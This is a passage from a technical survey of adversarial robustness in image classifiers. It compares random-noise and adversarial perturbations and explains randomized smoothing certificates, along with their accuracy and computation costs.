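The probability that random noise changes the decision stays below one half at any noise strength, because half of all noise patterns move the image away from the boundary. The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values, although noise with σ = 0.5 would push many values past them.

For a linear classifier, r is the lead divided by the fastest rate at which the rival can close it. Noise changes the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ times that rate, and the label flips when the lead falls below zero. Doubling the lead therefore has the same effect as halving σ, if the rate stays the same.

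### The square root of the dimension

The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squared numbers, one per input value, and each averages σ², so the length is close to σ√n. For 3,072 values and σ = 0.5, that is about 28. The shortest perturbation that changes the label has length 1, but random noise 28 times as long changes it only 2.3% of the time.

A random pattern spreads its length over n = 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to the decision boundary. Moving in a random direction typically narrows the gap between the top class's score and a rival's at about 1/√n of the fastest possible rate, so random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. An adversarial perturbation can be smaller because it combines thousands of small effects that would mostly cancel in random noise.

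The number of input values affects the flip probability only if we hold the total length of the noise fixed. If σ and r stay the same, the probability is the same for 100 values as for 3,072, because the formula doesn't contain n. But suppose the noise has a typical length of 5 and the boundary is at distance 1. With 100 values, σ is 0.5 and the label flips 2.3% of the time. With 3,072 values, σ is 0.09 and the probability is below one in 10²⁸. The same classifier can therefore look very different depending on whether a paper fixes the noise length or σ.

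### Boundaries that are not flat

A neural network's decision boundary may bend before the noise reaches it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a theorem about how much it can bend with the square-root rule still holding. They choose m directions at random and look for the smallest perturbation that combines only those directions and changes the label. If m is 1, the image can only move along one random line. If m equals n, every perturbation is available, and the size of the smallest one that changes the label is the input margin.

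If an attacker can perturb an n-dimensional input only within a random m-dimensional subspace, the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision is about √(n/m) times the input margin. When m is 1% of n, this is about ten times the margin, which for large n is far less than the roughly √n times the margin needed along a single random direction.

The estimate is less precise for a single random line (m = 1). At the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, their limits are within about 15% of √(n/m) times the margin once m reaches 250. For m = 1, the same formulas give limits of 0.3√n and 33√n times the margin. Much of this range is unavoidable, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

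Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of a boundary by fitting balls against it from either side. At each point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. The square-root rule still holds, with slightly wider limits, if the curvature times the distance to the boundary is at most 0.2 × m/n, divided by a constant that is at least 1. For one random direction and 3,072 input values, the smallest ball's radius must therefore be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. The condition is so strict because a random line travels far before it meets the boundary, which has to stay nearly flat over that distance.

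The condition applies only to nearby boundaries between the top class and a rival class, and to each one separately, so it allows sharp corners where two of these boundaries meet.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured perturbation by the predicted one, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, even when m was only a hundredth of n. In another test, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random, and found a faint mixture that changed a photograph's label to "pineapple".

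These averages support the rule for partly random perturbations, but they go no lower than m/n = 1/100. For fully random noise, Fawzi and colleagues show only one picture, in which the noise needed to turn a cauliflower into an artichoke is clearly visible. They estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices through the boundary, and their estimates satisfied the theorem's condition when m was about a thousandth of n, which is still around 150 directions for an ImageNet photograph. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but networks built from piecewise linear functions have boundaries with kinks.

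### Noise that is unevenly spread

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replace smoothness with a looser condition. Around the image, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to the image than the closest boundary point and one slightly further away. If the planes are 10% nearer and 10% further, the limits on the required noise widen by 10% on each side. The condition must hold as far out as the noise reaches, roughly √n times the input margin, so it covers more than the image's immediate surroundings.

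They fix a flip probability, such as 1.5%, and work out how strong the noise must be to reach it. For noise spread evenly over all directions, the answer is again √n times the input margin, multiplied by a constant that depends on the chosen probability. Other kinds of noise have different factors:

- If every pixel changes by an independent random amount up to a fixed limit, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean norm. For weights that point in a random direction, that is about 0.8√n. For a classifier that uses only one pixel, it is 1, because there is nothing to cancel out.
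- If the noise is Gaussian but stronger in some directions than in others, the factor depends on how much of it lies along the classifier's weights. When all of it does, the factor is again 1, and random noise is about as damaging as an attack of the same length.

The classifier therefore tolerates random noise √n times larger than an attacker's perturbation only if the noise is largely unrelated to the directions to which the classifier is sensitive. Independent sensor noise may well meet this condition, but a change in lighting that shifts thousands of pixels together may not.

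To test the theory, Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and used it to predict how much noise VGG-19, a deep image network, would tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were close for every kind of uniform noise they tried. They also predicted how coarsely pixel values could be rounded before the label changed, and found that most photographs kept their label when the values were rounded to 3 bits, or eight levels.

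The prediction was less accurate for noise that affected only nearly white pixels. The theory predicted that changing the decision would take noise of between half and twice √n times the input margin, but for photographs with many white pixels, the network sometimes tolerated more. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction to the boundary isn't random with respect to them. The theory underestimated the network's tolerance here, but it would overestimate it for noise concentrated on the pixels that matter most.

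### Networks that rarely flip under noise

A classifier can look stable in every noise test and still have an adversarial perturbation close to almost every image. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability". Their first theorem covers an image at distance r from a flat boundary and random points drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around it. The probability that such a point lies across the boundary is at most

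$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

This limit shrinks exponentially with the number of input values. For 3,072 values and a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, it is about one in ten million.

Sutton and colleagues split standard image collections into pairs of classes, such as aeroplane and cat, and trained a small network on each pair. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss and moved the image along it until the label changed, using up to 256 steps and a maximum perturbation length of 5. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls whose radius was a multiple of the length of this gradient-based perturbation. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with all 1,000 classes.

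| Test images | Share that the attack flipped | At least one flip in 2,000, radius 2× attack | Radius 5× | Radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

*The random-noise columns give shares of the images that the attack flipped. The CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST figures are medians over several pairs of classes.*

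Results were similar on a set of German traffic signs. Noise flips decisions least often on ImageNet, as the theorem predicts, since ImageNet images have about 50 times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images.

The theorem doesn't match the numbers in the last column, though. If each CIFAR-10 image lay exactly one attack length from a flat boundary, 2,000 perturbations at ten times that length would flip the decision for at most one image in 5,000. The observed share was 40.6%. The most likely explanation is that the attack, which followed a single gradient direction, overestimated the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary 1.6 times nearer would produce about the observed share. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

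*Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues, 2024), a set of talk slides, compares random and adversarial perturbations of two images. Only 4 of 2,000 random perturbations changed the label of an aeroplane image, with pixel changes of up to 0.3. For a cat image, 83 of 2,000 did, with changes of up to 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Small adversarial perturbations changed the labels of both images.

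A gap between the classes hides this weakness from tests with random noise. Sutton and colleagues show this with two classes that each fill half of an n-dimensional ball. When the flat faces of the halves touch, most points lie within about 1/√n of the radius from the boundary. Random noise also moves a point towards the boundary by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the flip probability doesn't vanish as n grows. For noise as long as the radius, the probability is about a quarter. If a fixed gap separates the halves, noise of the same length almost never crosses it when n is large, but an attacker can still cross it with a perturbation only slightly longer than the gap. A classifier that passes a noise test may therefore have a real input margin, but that margin can be far smaller than the noise in the test.

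### Reading the same errors as evidence of nearby attacks

The rare flips counted in the slides can also be read quite differently, as a sign that adversarial perturbations much smaller than the noise exist. For a flat boundary, four flips in 2,000 (0.2%) would mean that the boundary is 2.9σ away. The noise has a length of about 55σ, so the boundary is about 19 times nearer than a typical noisy copy. For the cat, with 83 flips, it is about 32 times nearer.

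Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, build their argument on this calculation. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image is misclassified and the boundary is flat, its distance is

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In an image with 3,072 values, a noisy copy is typically 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Adversarial examples at such distances don't require a strangely shaped boundary, only a small error rate under noise.

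Ford and colleagues tested this on five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with a multi-step gradient-based attack. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so the results don't show how well the rule works for more robust images.

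They also show that, whatever the shape of the region where the classifier errs, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. A flat boundary keeps the copies as far from errors as the error rate allows. In the example above, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

This guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.7 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, as before, but the nearest error to the clean image would be 5.7 away instead of 0.23. The inequality allows such a classifier, though experiments suggest that real networks are nothing like it.

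Two of Ford and colleagues' cases don't fit a flat boundary. In the first, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, while an attack that could target any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the indri side. Unless the network classified more than a third of them as an indri, the indri region must be much smaller than everything on one side of a plane. The second case is a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training had made more robust to small attacks without improving its accuracy under noise.

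### Where the two accounts disagree

The two papers agree on the geometry but choose the amount of noise differently. Sutton and colleagues measure noise against the length of an attack and find that it rarely flips the label, while Ford and colleagues increase the noise until 1% of the labels are wrong. For a flat boundary, a 1% error rate requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary when the input has 3,072 values, and about 167 times as long for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the attack length, which is below both figures.

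Their claim that random sampling needs exponentially many samples to find fragile images also depends on keeping the radius R fixed as n grows. If R grows in proportion to √n, the upper limit in their theorem approaches a constant instead of zero, and they warn that noise of a fixed size per pixel behaves differently. A few hundred samples of strong noise can reveal an error rate of 1%. Estimating the distance to the boundary from that rate then takes little compute, but it relies on the boundary being nearly flat over the whole distance.

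Researchers disagree about how much training with noise helps against worst-case perturbations. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, it moderately increased the distance to the nearest error, though adversarial training increased it more. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large noise didn't significantly reduce the share of images open to attack, and that it lowered accuracy considerably. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as open to attack if any perturbation they tried up to length 5 succeeded, so moving the boundary from a distance of 0.5 to 1 wouldn't change the count. Accuracy was also lower in Ford and colleagues' experiments. A network they trained with noise at σ = 0.15 was right on 77.5% of test images with that noise, whereas an ordinary network was right on 95% of clean ones.

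Noise tests are still useful for exposing false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on Gaussian noise, and none did better than an undefended network. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made gradients uninformative, which stops attacks from finding errors that are still there. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so this doesn't affect it. But noise tests don't cover every disturbance. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from about 86% to 55%, although it helped against noise.

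### Why the nearest boundary is not enough

The flip probability depends on how much of the surrounding space belongs to other classes, and the distance to the nearest boundary point is a poor measure of that. Suppose an image with 3,072 input values has an input margin of 1, meaning that its nearest boundary point is at distance 1, and we add noise with σ = 0.5. If the boundary is flat, 2.3% of the noisy copies change label. If the only other class fills a small ball that begins at distance 1, almost none of them do, because the noise vector has a length of about 28 and almost always misses the ball. If the original class fills only a ball of radius 1 around the image, almost all of them change label.

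The probability that random noise changes the decision also depends on the number of boundaries. Two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the image at distance 1, double it to 4.6%. Ten boundaries at the same distance, all perpendicular to each other, raise it to 21%. With several boundaries, the probability can exceed one half, as it must have for the older networks that labelled almost every noisy photograph a bottle.

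When boundaries are neither parallel nor perpendicular, adding their separate probabilities counts some noise patterns twice. In the constructed two-number stop-sign classifier, the boundary with yield is 1.92 away and the one with speed limit is 2.40 away. If we add noise with σ = 1 to both numbers, yield scores higher than stop with a probability of 2.7%, and speed limit does so with a probability of 0.8%. The two boundaries face in similar directions, so most of the noise that puts speed limit above stop also puts yield above it. The label therefore changes with a probability of about 2.9%, which is less than the 3.5% we get by adding the two probabilities.

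### Estimating average-case robustness

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) studies average-case robustness, which is the probability that the label stays the same under noise, or one minus the flip probability. The paper compares two images that both have an adversarial example nearby. Around one of them, 99% of the neighbouring points have the right label, and around the other only 1% do. A worst-case test rates both images as not robust, although almost any disturbance would change the second image's label.

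The direct way to estimate this probability is to classify many noisy copies and count how many keep the label. Halving the estimate's error takes four times as many copies, and Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 per image for small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Estimating the probability of rare flips takes even more. If the flip probability is 0.00003, there is about a 73% chance that none of 10,000 copies flips.

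For linear classifiers, Han and colleagues derive an exact formula that avoids the double counting. With $r_j$ for the distance to the boundary with rival j, and K classes,

$$P(\text{no flip}) = \Phi_C\left(\frac{r_1}{\sigma}, \dots, \frac{r_{K-1}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_C$ is the probability that K − 1 correlated Gaussian variables all stay below the listed limits. The matrix C contains their correlations, each of which is the cosine of the angle between the shortest paths to two boundaries. For yield and speed limit in the constructed example, the cosine is 0.86. With two classes, the formula reduces to Φ(r/σ).

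In general, computing $\Phi_C$ also requires random sampling, but for a ten-class problem each sample is nine numbers instead of 3,072 and doesn't require running the network. The formula works approximately for non-Gaussian noise, as long as the pixels vary independently and no small group of them dominates the sum.

For a neural network, Han and colleagues replace each distance with the one-step gradient estimate, which becomes less reliable farther from the image. For boundaries with a simple quadratic shape, they prove that the error grows with the noise and the ratio of curvature to slope. Their second estimator therefore uses a linear approximation that stays accurate over larger perturbations.

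Both estimators make it practical to compare whole datasets. Han and colleagues used them to find vulnerable images and compare classes. They found that standard networks were considerably more robust on some classes than on others, so a network's average flip rate can hide classes whose labels change much more easily.

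## What a vote over noisy copies can guarantee

Random noise rarely hits the small perturbations that an attacker can find, so a classifier that passes a noise test may still be fragile. Randomized smoothing makes noise part of the classifier by labeling many noisy copies of each image and returning the most common label. Because a small change to the image can shift the vote only gradually, the vote count gives a perturbation size below which the winning label provably can't change.

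### One image, many votes

Randomized smoothing takes any existing classifier, known as the base classifier, and builds a second one on top of it, the smoothed classifier. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the base classifier on the noisy copy and record only its label.
3. Repeat, often thousands of times.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

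A class's vote share is the fraction of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to it. The smoothed classifier uses the true shares over all possible noise, which we can only estimate from a finite number of copies.

A vote share is the fraction of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to a class. Suppose it labels 1,000 noisy copies of the constructed stop sign at σ = 0.5, and 900 come out as stop, 80 as yield and 20 as speed limit (these numbers are also constructed). The vote shares are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, whereas the softmax probability of 0.84 for stop came from one run on the clean photograph. A two-class network that gives stop a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy has a vote share of 1 for stop, while a network that gives stop a probability of 0.99 on the clean photograph can lose the vote if noise changes enough of its labels. Vote shares depend only on the labels,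 so changing the softmax temperature does not affect them.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. A single run of the base classifier is as easy to fool as before, so a system has to take the vote on every input that needs the guarantee.

### PixelDP and the first guarantee

PixelDP, introduced by Lecuyer and colleagues in 2018, was the first method to give large networks a guarantee based on a sufficient lead in average scores. It borrows from differential privacy, which protects individual records in a database by adding enough noise to released statistics that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the output. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

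PixelDP averages the softmax scores of the noisy runs instead of counting votes. The noise ensures that a perturbation up to a chosen size L can't raise any class's average score above q times its old value plus a small allowance t. The same limit applies in reverse, from the perturbed image back to the original, so an average score of A can't fall below (A − t)/q. If $A_a$ is the top class's average score and $A_j$ a rival's, the label is safe when the lowest possible value of the first still exceeds the highest possible value of the second. Rearranged, this is the condition that Lecuyer and colleagues prove:

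$$A_a > q^2 \max_{j \neq a} A_j + (1 + q)\,t$$

In the paper's notation, q is $e^\epsilon$ and t is δ. The guarantee depends mostly on the ratio between the top two scores, since the top score must be more than q² times the runner-up's.

If the average scores are 0.90 and 0.08, with q = 2.72 and t = 0.05, an attack can at worst lower the top score to 0.31 and raise the runner-up's to 0.27, so the label doesn't change. For noise added directly to the image at σ = 0.5, these values of q and t correspond to a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.20 under the paper's formula.

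If the averages are exact, the guarantee from this condition has no chance of failing. In practice the system estimates them from a limited number of runs, so Lecuyer and colleagues replace the top score with a lower confidence limit and the others with upper limits. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

The noise can also be added inside a network instead of to the image. In one ImageNet experiment, it was added inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, placed in front of an existing classifier. This avoided retraining the whole classifier. The reported certified robust accuracy was 60% for perturbations up to 0.1, while accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 69%.

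### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for Gaussian noise. If the top class has a vote share of $p_A$ and the runner-up a share of $p_B$, the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

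Here Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 for a share of one half, 1.28 for 0.90 and −1.28 for 0.10. Three pairs of shares at σ = 0.5 give these radii:

| Top share | Runner-up's share | Gap | Φ⁻¹ of the two shares | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.28 and −1.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 and −0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.13 and −1.64 | 0.44 |

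*Constructed shares.*

The first radius is more than three times the one PixelDP's condition gave for the same two numbers. The other two pairs have the same gap but different radii, just as predictions with the same probability gap can have different logit margins. It takes a larger change to the input to raise a runner-up from 5% of the votes than from 25%, and this more than makes up for the lower top share.

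The formula again divides a lead by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close it. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that a perturbation of length d changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share by at most d/σ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2d/σ. This is a Lipschitz guarantee in which the noise level σ limits the slope. It requires no analysis of the network's layers and applies to base classifiers of any kind and size.

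### The least favourable classifier

Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by asking which base classifier, among those with the given vote shares, would lose the vote under the smallest perturbation. Perturbing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Copies at the back of the cloud become less likely and copies at the front more likely, by a factor that depends only on how far forward a copy lies.

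The worst base classifier for shares of 0.90 and 0.08 therefore labels the rear 90% of the cloud "stop" and the front 8% "yield". An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about telling two distributions apart, shows that no other arrangement loses more votes. Its decision boundaries are flat planes at right angles to the perturbation, which makes it a linear classifier. After a shift of length d, the two shares are

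$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.90) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.08) + \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "stop" with 61% of the votes and "yield" with 34%. At length 0.67, both have 47.5%, and for longer perturbations "yield" wins.

The guarantee is tight, meaning that no formula based on the same two shares can guarantee a larger radius. For every perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with these shares for which a different class would win the vote. The network in use may be very different from that classifier, so its label may stay the same under much larger perturbations.

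With two classes and a linear base classifier, the smoothed classifier gives the same labels as the base classifier, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. If that distance is 0.64, the top class gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and 74% at σ = 1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.64 in both cases. Stronger noise can make a decision more robust only if the base classifier still recognises the image in the noise.

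Ford and colleagues used nearly the same formula to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but they had to assume a nearly flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues don't need that assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can calculate a neural network's true vote shares exactly, so the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates the winning class's share by sampling. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess which class wins, then draws 100,000 new ones to estimate that class's share. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate, because a class can win a small sample by luck.

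The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower confidence limit on the top share. It assumes that one other class gets all the remaining votes, which simplifies the radius to σ times Φ⁻¹ of that lower limit. If the limit is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. With an error rate of 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a radius within which the label can change.

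Each of these steps makes the radius smaller. For the constructed stop sign at σ = 0.5, the two-share formula gives a radius of 0.67. Assuming all the remaining votes go to "yield" reduces it to 0.64. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for "stop", the lower limit on the "stop" share is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the limit is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56.

Assuming that one rival gets all the remaining votes reduces the guaranteed radius only slightly when the top class has a high share, but it can remove most of the guarantee when many rivals split a large remainder. If the top class has 55% of the votes and its strongest rival has 5%, the assumption cuts the radius from 0.44 to 0.06. If the top class has 45% and no rival has more than 5%, the two-share formula gives a radius of 0.38, but the procedure abstains.

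The number of copies also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even when every copy votes for the same class, the lower limit on its share stays below one:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on the vote share | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

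*Calculated for an error rate of 0.001.*

At σ = 0.25, a vote over 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, however stable the decision is. Images that reach this limit all get the same certified radius, even if some are far more robust than others.

Hu and colleagues, who work on the rival Lipschitz approach, consider even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses, and say that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. The second point seems overstated. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, takes twice as many copies to keep the same ceiling. For an image with a less one-sided vote, it takes about 2.4 times as many to keep the same precision. That adds substantially to an already large amount of computation, but the increase is small relative to the reduction in errors. Cohen and colleagues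 also found that certified accuracy wasn't very sensitive to the error rate.

A system that needs only the label can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the two highest vote counts and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can't change the true winner, but an attacker can use one to make the vote so close that the procedure often abstains, which may also be a problem for a classifier used in driving.

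### The cost in accuracy

Noise strong enough to give a useful radius also hides detail, so the base classifier has to recognise noisy images. Networks trained only on clean images are bad at this. Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they left the noise out of training, and Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images for the same reason.

The alternative is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The guarantee still applies because the cleaning step and the classifier together count as one base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with an existing diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) and an existing classifier. Without training either model further, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above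 the previous best.

A diffusion model can misestimate the noise and return an image unlike any the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this by adjusting the noise for each training image to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, then training the classifier on the result.

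| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Clean accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 | Clean accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

*ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues (2019) and Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025). Clean accuracy is that of the same smoothed classifier on unperturbed images, and it differs between rows because larger radii need stronger noise.*

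Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. They describe their results as a new state of the art, but the lead over the 71% from 2022 could be chance. When they tested the earlier method themselves, with further training of the classifier, certified accuracy was 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3. The progress since 2019 is much larger than this uncertainty.

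A radius of 3 requires a nearly unanimous vote. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and noise levels of 0.5 and 1, and only the higher level can reach that radius. At that level, the base classifier must label at least 9,997 of the 10,000 copies correctly, which it did for 29 of the 100 images.

Choosing the noise level σ involves a trade-off, because weak noise gives higher accuracy at small radii but can't certify large ones. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% to 57% and then 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1. A better base classifier reduces this trade-off, but even in 2025, clean accuracy was still 11 points lower with the stronger noise than with the weaker.

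These radii also allow only small changes to an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 0.5 lets each value change by about a third of one step on its 0-to-255 scale. A slight change in lighting can exceed that. Smoothing also gives poor guarantees on large images when a change is measured by the largest difference in any single pixel value, a limitation several papers have studied.

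Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 and divides the noise by four, but keeps most of the detail that identifies the object. Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers can therefore raise σ with the resolution and certify larger radii.

### The cost in computation

An ordinary classifier runs once per image, but Cohen and colleagues' certification method ran the classifier 100,100 times per ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Certification is therefore too slow for a car approaching a stop sign, although prediction without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

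Recent methods try to avoid most of these runs, but each gives up part of the original guarantee or relies on an extra approximation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a separate set of images to correct those predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and treat all but its last layer as linear around the image to calculate how noise would spread the logits. They then draw samples from a distribution over class probabilities. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, and certified accuracy above that of ordinary smoothing without any noise training. But their confidence limit is for the vote share in the approximate model, while the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a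 limit on the real vote share. Linear approximations also get worse as the noise grows. This makes the results of Lin, Mazumder and colleagues hard to compare with those from actual votes.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute and can be as simple as checking whether the top score exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on a set of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future images both pass the test and have a label that a perturbation has changed. This holds for any perturbation within the chosen radius. A confidence threshold set with robustness in mind can thus support a guarantee against attacks.

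In an ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image certified 70% of images. The shorter test used 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label by vote, and 56% of images passed. Using the full certificate whenever an image failed the shorter test raised the certified share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

The weakness is that the 5% applies to the whole stream of images, whereas an ordinary certificate applies to each image separately. If stop signs made up 2% of the stream, the test could wrongly approve every perturbed stop sign and still meet its guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover individual inputs or classes.

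### When every vote counts the same

A vote for stop with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object that this throws away information that users need. In a two-class problem, the network could assign 95% of the noisy copies to the same class, each with a probability barely above one half. The certified radius would be large even though the network had little confidence in its decision on any copy.

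They checked whether this happens in practice by comparing certified radii with softmax scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using Cohen and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.25. The two were almost unrelated: many ImageNet photographs had low scores but large radii, and some CIFAR-10 images had high scores but small radii. Part of the ImageNet result may come from the radius ceiling of 0.95, which many images reached, and from the 1,000 classes, which tend to lower the top score, but neither number can substitute for the other.

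The guarantee holds despite this objection. If 95% of the copies vote for stop, the label won't change within the certified radius, even if the network chose it by a narrow margin on each of those copies. But the radius doesn't show whether the network had much evidence for that label.

To keep this information, Kumar and colleagues average the softmax scores over the noisy copies, as PixelDP does, and certify a radius within which the predicted class's average score stays above a chosen threshold. They do the same for its average lead over the highest-scoring other class, and the label can't change as long as that lead stays positive.

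The simplest guarantee uses only the average score over the noisy copies. If the average score for "stop" is 0.55, the worst case is a classifier that gives "stop" a score of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of only 0.06 could then push the average below one half.

But the recorded scores may rule that classifier out. Suppose stop scored exactly 0.55 on all 100,000 copies. Kumar and colleagues' second method estimates how often the score exceeds each of several levels, applies the worst-case argument to each level separately and adds up the results. In this example, the average provably stays above one half up to a radius of 0.58, nearly ten times as far. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method certified clearly more images than the simple version.

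The certified score is only as meaningful as the network's own scores, and Kumar and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee that these scores are calibrated. Temperature affects the certified score, although it does not affect the votes. In a two-class problem, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises a score of 0.55 to 0.88 on every copy without changing any labels. At very low temperatures, every score approaches 0 or 1, so the average score approaches the vote share.

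## How well confidence identifies fragile decisions

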